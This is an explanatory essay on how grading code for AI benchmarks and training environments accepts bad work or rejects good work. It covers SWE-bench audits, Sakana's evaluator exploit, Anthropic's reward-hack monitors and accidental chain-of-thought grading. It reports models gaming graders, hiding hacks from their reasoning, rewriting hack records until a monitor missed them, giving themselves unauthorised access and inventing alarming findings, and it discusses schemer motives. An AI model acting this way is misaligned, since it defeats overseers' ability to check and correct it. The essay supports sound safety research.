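Suppose a task asks for a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and the grading code runs the model's program on a few pairs and checks the results. If the only pairs are (3, 5) and (2, 9), a program that always returns the second number will pass. This is a false pass, where the grading code accepts bad work. A false failure is when it rejects correct work, which may happen if it expects "5" and a correct program prints "5.0".

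Reducing one error can increase the other. Adding tests catches more bad programs, but each new test may also reject correct programs by requiring something the task never mentioned.

Tests can't grade some work, such as essays, so companies often use a second AI model to read and score it. These graders also make both errors, for instance by accepting a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

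SWE-bench, from which OpenAI selected its 500 tasks, grades models with tests. Each task comes from a real repair to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the problem. The grading code then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the original repair and passed after it, so passing these should mean the model has solved the problem. The second group passed both before and after, and checks that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model has to pass every test without seeing any of them.

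The project's developers wrote the first group of tests to check their own repair, and another correct repair may look different. In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library had reported that a setting did nothing. The developers decided to retire the setting and display a warning, and their test required that warning word for word. The task description didn't mention a warning, and the developers had settled its wording in a discussion that the model couldn't see.

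### Three reviewers for every task

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove tasks like this. It recruited 93 developers with experience in Python, who reviewed 1,699 tasks picked at random from the original benchmark. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully assessed. The reviewers didn't need to know the 12 projects in advance, but they had time to study them.

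Three developers reviewed each task separately. They rated how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, each from 0 to 3. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a 2 from one reviewer was enough to remove a task. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, or about 1,160. OpenAI chose its 500 from the remaining 540 or so.

This review was careful by the standards of the audits in earlier sections. The reviewers worked independently, any one of them could reject a task, and OpenAI published all their ratings. After the review, the score of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models at the time, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

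OpenAI also rebuilt the software that runs the tests, because some tests had failed only on computers set up differently from the original developers'. That problem may not be fully solved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that evaluates models, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems.

Both questions reviewers had to answer were about false failures. Reviewers could mention other problems in a free-form note, and OpenAI gave "easily gamed" tests as an example, but they didn't have to rate how easily each task's tests could be gamed, so the review was more likely to miss false passes. OpenAI's focus on false failures was understandable, since it used the benchmark to track whether models were becoming dangerously autonomous and had found that faulty tasks made models look less capable than they were.

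### What the first review missed

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

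The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks. OpenAI considered these extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the best model or person. The percentages it published correspond to:

- 49 tasks whose tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. In one, the tests called a function by a name that the description never gave, so a working solution failed if it used any other name.
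- 26 tasks whose tests checked for something the description didn't ask for. One came from a repair that had fixed three problems at once. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- 7 tasks with other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't include the other 362 tasks. But o3 had solved those consistently, so few of them can have had tests that rejected most correct solutions.

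Choosing tasks this way also made false passes hard to find. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 sometimes failed, and a model is more likely to pass a task every time if the task's tests accept bad work. The two reviews, 18 months apart, therefore both mainly checked for false failures. Balancer's two reviews in 2022 also shared a gap, although the firms used different methods.

The 82 tasks are harder to excuse, because they had the kinds of fault that the 2024 reviewers were asked to find. But a fairly good review could still have missed this many. If all of the roughly 1,160 tasks that OpenAI removed were faulty, the reviewers caught 1,160 out of at least 1,242, or about 93%. OpenAI thought its strict rule had probably removed some sound tasks too, which would make the real rate lower. Even a 93% detection rate would leave about one in six of the remaining tasks faulty, because more than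 two-thirds of the tasks were faulty before the review. Anyone relying on reviewed grading code would therefore want to know how much of it was faulty beforehand.

### Passing an impossible task from memory

A model can pass a test with an unstated requirement if it has already learned the requirement. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new option that the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the option's name and roughly when the project introduced it, details that appear in the project's public release notes.

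OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. They had evidently been trained on this material, which is unsurprising because the projects and the benchmark are public.

If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without such knowledge, a model working only from the descriptions could score at most 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, so further gains could easily have come from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

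### The replacement was faulty too

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be harder and more realistic, but it also took its tasks from the history of real software projects. OpenAI later audited the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The audit began with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and models' past attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and inspecting the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. The review by agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers' review found 249. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so any faults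 in those tasks remain uncounted.

This time OpenAI looked for false passes as well. The engineers identified tests that could accept incomplete work as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The agents did so in 4.1%, or about 30 tasks. The two methods disagreed more about this than about any other type of fault, perhaps because false passes are harder to recognise. A false failure can leave a good solution that failed as visible evidence. To find a false pass, a reviewer often has to imagine a bad solution that nobody has submitted yet, as Euler's reviewers would have had to imagine a ruinous donation.

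Model scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. It could have passed them by submitting incomplete work that the tests accepted, by guessing an unstated requirement or by remembering the original solution, and the score doesn't show which.

OpenAI sells models that take these tests, so it has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail. Its first audit mostly found faults that made models look worse than they were. But it published examples that anyone can check, and its second audit reported faults that made models look better.

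### Programs that avoided the correctness check

Other researchers had already criticised SWE-bench Verified for false passes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu and colleagues proposed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests of AI agents. They applied it to existing benchmarks and found problems in many. SWE-bench Verified had too few test cases, and TAU-bench counted empty responses as successes. Zhu and colleagues estimated that such faults could make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse than it was, in relative terms.

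A false pass matters more when a system is searching for high scores, as Sakana AI discovered in February 2025. The Tokyo company had built a system that wrote programs for Nvidia's graphics chips in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. It generated many versions of each program, tested them and kept the ones that scored best. Sakana announced programs that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones.

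Outside readers tried some of the programs within days and found that the results were wrong. One supposedly faster program was slower. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check, and it withdrew some of its claims.

The system kept whatever scored well, and programs that exploited the fault scored very well. This happened without a thief or any instruction to cheat. Sakana had published the programs, so outsiders could find the fault just by rerunning them with their own timing and checks. A speed-up of 100 times over code that specialists had already tuned also gave good reason for suspicion. Smaller gains from the same fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

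Sakana's evaluation code also selected which programs the system would build on, which a benchmark doesn't normally do. This made it more like the grading code used in training, about which much less is public.

### Anthropic's check before training

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) describes how the company reviewed the training environments for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Before training, Anthropic checked the environments for opportunities to hack the reward and for instructions that didn't match what the grading code rewarded. It found and fixed numerous problems, but some faulty environments got through and the model was trained on them.

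Anthropic had not measured how effective the check was, so the share of faults it caught is unknown. The faults' consequences are also uncertain. When employees first used the model, it sometimes took unwelcome actions to get around obstacles, such as giving itself more access than it was allowed. Anthropic attributes this mainly to situations that training did not cover, but thinks errors in building the environments may have contributed.

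A second layer of protection monitors the model's attempts during training. Anthropic did test this layer on a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitoring flagged about 90% of them often enough that the company would have treated them as a severe issue. It did not reliably catch cases where the model did only the part of a task that counted towards the score. It also missed a case where the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it.

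Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to make hacks that the monitor had reliably caught less noticeable by rewriting the records of them. The monitor still flagged all of them as severe after a single rewrite. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 edits, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't train its models against the monitor.

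The 90% figure is better evidence than most auditors can offer about their own work, but it covers only hacks people already knew about. The Berkeley experiment with seven known flaws had the same limitation.

### Graders that read what they should have ignored

Current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read it for signs that a model is exploiting a fault in its grading code. This works only if the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good, so developers try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward calculation.

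In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed that some of their grading had mistakenly covered the models' reasoning. With this fault, the score can also depend on text that the grader should never have seen. It doesn't necessarily cause a false pass or a false failure, since the final answer might still get the right score most of the time.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning during training. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by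 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

About 11 of every 100 hacks at the start went unmentioned in the reasoning. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the total, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and about 46 of those 126 went unmentioned. The number that a reader of the reasoning would have missed roughly quadrupled.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the model's reasoning. The model in that run mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in the faulty run. Both results come from small-scale work, and a larger run could show a stronger or weaker effect. The faulty run was not part of any released model.

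Anthropic's error did reach released models. Anthropic found that a technical fault had given its reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same fault affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the fault changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it may have made Mythos Preview somewhat better at reasoning without writing its thoughts down, or at keeping secrets.

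### How easy was the error to find?

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, criticised the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It pointed out that the fault had gone unnoticed "for a long time", and that a separate technical error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning to the grading. The reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently because of confusion within Anthropic about whether it wanted to avoid this at all.

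Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received could probably have caught the error that affected 8% of episodes. The arithmetic supports this, since the chance that 100 random episodes include no faulty ones is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of including a faulty episode.

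The reviewer would also have to know that the reasoning didn't belong there. Someone checking only whether the scores were right could have looked at a faulty example and approved it. Redwood admits it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic. It also notes that Anthropic relied very little on the models' reasoning when assessing their risks, so protecting it was not a top priority.

Redwood's other suggestion, which needs less attention from the reviewer, is to change the reasoning in a random sample of episodes, leave everything else the same and recalculate the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grading code must be using the reasoning. The rule that reasoning should not affect the reward is an invariant, like the solvency rule at Euler, and a program can test it in every environment without anyone guessing how the fault got there. Redwood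 estimates that one person could have set up a reasonably reliable process in a couple of weeks.

### An outside review of OpenAI's analysis

In the same article, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect this error automatically, ran it on past training and found it had made the same mistake. Some of its grader models had access to the reasoning of the models they were scoring. The error affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the faulty grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

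OpenAI showed its analysis to Redwood Research before publishing it. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees that the error probably did little harm. OpenAI's main evidence was that seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that a standard measure of how much the models' reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training without the error and got a similar result on that measure.

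Redwood Research judged that this removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. The remaining doubt is about rare effects. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in one in every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only 15 in every million attempts overall, too few for either measure to detect. But training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

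Redwood could not narrow this down much further because the answer depends on how much training OpenAI had done, which is a commercial secret. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but Redwood still said the evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspected the company of choosing what to report.

Redwood was able to publish its own assessment, but outside evaluators don't always have that freedom. METR (2026), which tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

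## How far the comparison with AI training holds

One proposal for training safer AI models would rely heavily on reviewing grading code. Developers would make sure that the model can't game any of its training environments (tasks with their tools and grading code). A model that pursued reward for its own ends would then earn no more than one that did every task as intended, so training would not favour it.

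A good score doesn't show why a model did well. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sorts the models that training might produce by their motives. A "training saint" pursues the goal that the reward specifies. A reward-seeker values the reward itself and does the task only to get it. A schemer seeks reward to help itself or other AIs gain power later, perhaps because behaving well will keep training from changing its goals. Carlsmith's gut estimate was a roughly 25% chance of substantial scheming in a goal-directed model that was somewhat more capable than humans, understood that it was in training, and had learned by the standard methods of the time on varied, long tasks.

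Describing a model's motives is a way to predict what it will do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes models, explicitly makes no claim about whether anything resembling a motive exists inside the model.

### What equal scores would achieve

Suppose the task is to write a faster program, and a fault in the grading code gives full marks to programs that skip half the work. Training then favours a reward-seeker, which exploits the fault and always passes, over a model that does the task as intended and sometimes fails. Once the developers repair the fault, the reward-seeker loses this advantage.

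The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of pressure. It applies to GRPO, a training method in which the model attempts each task several times and training compares each attempt with the others in its group:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Δθ is the weight a behaviour gains, on a logarithmic scale, from one batch of attempts. π is the share of attempts that include the behaviour, Ā is how far above average those attempts scored, and κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up. If gaming the grader earns nothing extra, Ā is zero and the behaviour gains no weight. The report compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs and found that a behaviour's starting frequency and scoring advantage together predicted changes better than starting frequency alone.

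However, equal scores give neither kind of model an advantage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, points out that training can't penalise a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader wants. Other influences then decide which kind of model emerges. Carlsmith expects schemers to be at some disadvantage, because they have to spend effort working out how good behaviour serves their long-term plans. But there is also a counting argument for expecting schemers, which is that far more long-term goals would lead a model to scheme than would lead it to do the task for the intended reason.

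So perfect grading would remove an important cause of reward-seeking, but it would not show that a model had the motives its developers wanted.

### No exploit within the model's reach

The formula also shows why the proposal doesn't need perfect grading code. If no attempt ever includes a particular hack, π is zero, and training can't strengthen that hack, however well it would have scored. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many current models never learn some high-scoring hacks because they never try them during training. The developers therefore only need to make sure that the model they are training can't find any exploits.

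This requirement is weaker, but it changes with every model. At Zcash, a researcher found the Orchard flaw with a model released the day before, after searches with slightly older models had missed it. A set of environments that was safe for last year's model may become unsafe with a newer one, even if the code is unchanged. A model also improves during training, so it could become able to find an exploit halfway through a run.

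Whether a model finds a fault in a reward function also depends on whether it is looking for one. A model that just does its tasks may never submit the strange answer that exposes the fault, much as honest Zcash wallets never used the wrong base. A reward-seeker is more likely to read the test files and work out what they fail to check. So the absence of hacks in ordinary attempts is weak evidence about what a reward-seeker could find. A better test would instruct a strong model to get full marks without doing the task.

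### Ten faulty environments in a thousand

An auditor of EulerSwap had five files to examine, but a developer may train a model on a very large number of environments, and the proposal requires all of them to be sound. If there are 1,000 environments and each independently has a 99% chance of being sound, about ten will be faulty, and the chance that all are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

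| Chance that each environment is sound | Expected number of faulty ones in 1,000 | Chance that all 1,000 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.7% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even 99% looks generous when at least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty after three people had reviewed each one.

This result may be too pessimistic, because it assumes independence and environments often share code. If the 1,000 environments use just 20 grading programs, each with a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all are sound rises to about 82%. *The behavioral selection model* says developers might use only a handful of kinds of reward function. Reviewers could then examine each shared program very closely. But a fault in one of the 20 would affect about 50 environments, so the average number of faulty environments is still ten. Sharing code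 also does not remove faults specific to one task, such as a test that checks the wrong thing.

### Where training is harder to protect than a smart contract

A model in training makes an enormous number of attempts. A hack with a one in a million chance of occurring in each attempt has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million attempts. But a single lucky attempt changes the model little. By the Beam formula, a behaviour that occurs in one attempt in a million gains only a thousandth as much per batch as an equally high-scoring one that occurs in one in a thousand. The number of attempts is therefore most worrying for hacks that a model would try now and then anyway. It would matter less for a hack like the Balancer theft, which required someone to combine several features deliberately, except that a capable model might also work out such a combination by reasoning.

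A more serious difference seems to be that training normally rewards a successful hack. A person who finds a flaw in a smart contract can steal the money, claim a bounty or do nothing. A model normally earns a high score for exploiting a fault and nothing for reporting it, so training pushes it towards the exploit. Many flaws in the audit record did no harm for years because nobody dishonest noticed them, but developers can't count on similar luck in training.

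The model may also become better than its reviewers at finding faults. This is less of a problem while the reviewers can use AI models too, because those models would be at most about one generation behind. Even that gap may have mattered at Zcash, though. Once the new model exists, its developers can use it to search the old environments for faults. But a scheming model might not report everything it finds, so the developers would want other models and people to search too.

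### Where training is easier to protect

Developers can log every attempt and read the logs before anyone outside the company uses the model. This is a large advantage when a hack looks odd, as Sakana's hundredfold speed-ups did, but it helps much less when a hack looks like ordinary good work. People can't read millions of attempts, so developers use automated monitors, which they can test only on hacks they already know about.

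A developer who notices a hack can repair the grader and train again. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, did this at Anthropic while training a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to make up alarming ones. They then planted behaviours in the models under investigation and rewarded the auditor with a yes-or-no score, and it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. Their third design had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which was harder to game. They also included models with nothing planted, to keep false alarms rare. The resulting auditor matched Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, on their overall evaluation.

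That is a good example of what training allows and a live smart contract mostly doesn't. But repeating a run is much cheaper for a small research model than for a company's largest one, and a company with a release date may not want to repeat one. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models before discovering that some of their graders had read the models' reasoning. Repairs can also mislead developers, because if they fix only the hacks they notice, the ones that remain in later runs will be those they are worst at noticing.

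Training involves no irreversible transfer of money, and a developer can discard a bad model and return to a checkpoint, which is a saved earlier version, whereas Euler's users depended on the thief deciding to return their money. This advantage weakens once the model is doing real work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that companies use models internally long before release, and that a misaligned one might run unauthorised copies of itself or corrupt its successor. Further training may not reliably fix the model either. Højmark and colleagues argue that punishing a reward-seeking model may only teach it what graders want in that situation, without changing its general tendency to seek reward.

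Finally, developers can have a strong model search for faults before training starts, as protocol teams use auditors before launch. Unlike a protocol team, a developer can keep the environments private and repeat the search as often as it likes before the model being trained sees them. But as with a penetration test, a search that finds nothing proves little. People may also notice faults that a model misses or judges differently, as OpenAI's engineers did in the audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

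The developers' advantages help most against hacks that are common and easy to recognise. They protect much less against a rare false pass that neither the reviewers nor the monitors would look for.

### What an undetected fault does to a model

A model that exploits a fault in one environment might learn a narrow trick, such as skipping work on one kind of programming task. It might also become more inclined to pursue reward everywhere, in which case ten faults in a thousand environments could have a large effect.

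A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found, according to Højmark and colleagues, that training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave more in situations unlike those they had trained on. Inoculation prompting partly prevented this. The technique changes the training instructions to match more closely what the grader actually rewards, for instance by permitting the hack, so that the model isn't learning to disobey.

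These results show that the effects of reward hacking can spread well beyond the original task. Because the training involved open hacking, they don't show how much would spread from a rare fault that the model exploited only occasionally. The spread may also be uneven. *The behavioral selection model* describes an Anthropic model that pursued reward hacking when programming but behaved well in chat, so testing it only in chat would have missed the problem.

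Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They further trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. In one test, one copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more the two copies differed in how they behaved, the more the model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

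They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. At a late checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 programming evaluations, the late model also leaned more towards coding styles that it believed its grader preferred, such as a certain kind of quotation mark. Its responses to the preferences of other authorities changed less.

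This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during that run, but it doesn't show that faulty graders caused the increase. Reward-seeking might have increased with sound graders too, since working out what a grader rewards is useful in almost any environment. A more relevant comparison uses a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, against 33 in the unmodified model. But that training taught hacking deliberately, which is a much stronger influence than a few overlooked faults would be.

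The o3 result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The replication attempt was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original finding, but it is a reason not to treat the increase as inevitable.

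Theory may eventually explain the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing budget, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a much simpler model, in which even an initially very rare tendency can come to dominate if training is varied enough.

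If this is right, adding environments creates two problems for the proposal, because it makes a fault somewhere more likely and strengthens general strategies such as reward-seeking even where the grading is sound. However, doing what the developers intended is also a general strategy, and with clear instructions and accurate graders it should score just as well. The framework identifies which pressures to measure, but gives no estimate of how many undetected faults a real training run contains or how strongly they favour reward-seeking. A more direct experiment would plant faults in ten of a thousand environments and measure how the model's behaviour changed in the other 990.

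### What an independent reviewer would need

Besides the grading code, reviewers would need the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use, the settings of the actual training run and a sample of real attempts with their scores. Nomad's flaw depended on a starting value that was not obvious from the contract's logic, and a grader can go wrong in the same way if someone connects it to the wrong data. Reviewers should also be able to submit bad work of their own and see whether it passes.

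Apollo Research has proposed a broader version of this, which it calls a training-run assessment. Outsiders would examine a model's environments, reward signals, checkpoints, recorded attempts and training examples, as well as the developer's response to any warning signs. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

Faults in a reward function are easiest to fix when reviewers find them before training, because the developer doesn't have to repeat any of it. Reviewers would also need to return during training, when the model may have found hacks that nobody predicted. A review of only the finished model comes too late to avoid repeating training or to catch those hacks as they emerge.

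The grading code would need another review whenever it changed or was used to train a more capable model. Developers add environments continually, so reviewing everything each time would be slow. They could instead record a fingerprint of each version, as ChainSecurity did for EulerSwap, and have reviewers examine only the changes and the code those changes depend on. Someone would also have to check that the training run used the version the reviewers had approved. Nomad, for example, deployed code that differed from the version its auditors had reviewed.

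A fixed fee gives reviewers little financial reason to keep looking after they find the obvious faults, whereas a bounty rewards persistence. Environments are commercial secrets, so a bounty would probably have to be limited to vetted people, as CISA's bounties are. Rosu and Wang's first auditor shows the risk of basing pay on how alarming a finding sounds. A developer could instead pay only for faults that a reviewer demonstrates with a bad answer that passes. It could also plant faults and measure what share of them the reviewers find, a detection rate that most buyers of audits never get.

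### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

Outsiders have recently gained more access to AI companies, but only a little of it concerns training. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leading companies promised to let outside evaluators see how they train, test and deploy their models, with access similar to an employee's. Apollo cautions that this may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

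In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research says developers should support four claims about a model's attempts to subvert them. The first is that training did not incentivise subversion. Developers cannot support that claim without examining what their reward functions reward. The claim is narrower than the proposal to make every environment impossible to game, since a grader that accepts a lazy program may not directly encourage subversion.

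OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they give less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the agreements, under which six people from Apollo would work inside OpenAI for four months. One of their four topics was whether training incentivises subversion. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work.

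Apollo soon used that right. By 4 December it was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The dispute is about scope, which has also determined what many smart contract audits could find. Here the public learned of the dispute while the work was still going on, which is better than learning after a theft that the audit had excluded the vulnerable code.

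Another of the four assessors, Transluce, has a six-week assignment on OpenAI's premises. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will examine how well the company's internal evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Those evaluations are separate from the graders that reward a model in training, so a good result would not show that the graders were sound.

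There may also be too few people to do this work widely. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, noted that few outside organisations could assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely, and that the field lacked technical standards.

### Would the Illinois audits reach grading code?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The audits are annual and start in 2028. California and New York regulate the same companies but require no independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

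The law requires each developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models among the topics the framework must cover, but doesn't mention reward functions or grading code. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on these frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit somewhat more broadly, as covering the law's obligations and the company's internal controls for meeting them.

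On either description, an auditor would mainly check whether a company had done what the law and its own framework required. If the company had promised in its framework to check every environment for reward hacking before training, the auditor could ask for evidence that it had. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says developers must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which in that case might well include some grading code. Skadden adds that auditors must have technical expertise in AI safety, so they should be able to understand the code.

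If the framework made no such promise, the auditor would have little reason to ask about the graders. Even with the promise, an auditor could confirm that the company checked its graders without finding out whether they work. The developer also writes the framework, which gives it considerable influence over what the auditor can test, much as a protocol's team influences an audit by choosing its scope. A specific promise about grading code would expose the company to criticism that a vague one avoids. The Illinois audits are therefore unlikely to examine reward functions closely unless developers volunteer for it or the state asks for more.

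### The value of an incomplete review

Suppose reviewers find 70% of the faults in the example of 1,000 environments, and the developer repairs them. About three of the ten faulty environments remain. The chance that all 1,000 are free of faults is still about 5%, so nobody could honestly certify that a model had no way to game its training. But if the remaining faults yield about as much extra reward as the repaired ones and are about as easy to exploit, a reward-seeker's advantage falls by 70%, and by the Beam formula the pressure towards reward-seeking falls in the same proportion.

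Fixing some of a reward function's faults could help even if others remain, because a motive can survive training without earning the highest possible score. *The behavioral selection model* argues that developers are unlikely to train models until they reach the best-scoring behaviour, so intended motives could keep a large influence even if some others would earn slightly more. Reward-seeking's remaining advantage might also be too small to make up for the extra reasoning that Carlsmith describes. Nobody has measured that advantage or the effect of the extra reasoning well enough to say how few faults would be few enough.

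The faults that reviewers miss will tend to be the hard ones, and a model of similar ability should have trouble finding them too. A more capable model is more likely to find them, so reviewers would have to search again before each new generation trains on the same environments. They would also learn from each round which mistakes environment builders keep making. If most of the faults came from a single template, the developer could correct it once and avoid the same mistake in future environments.
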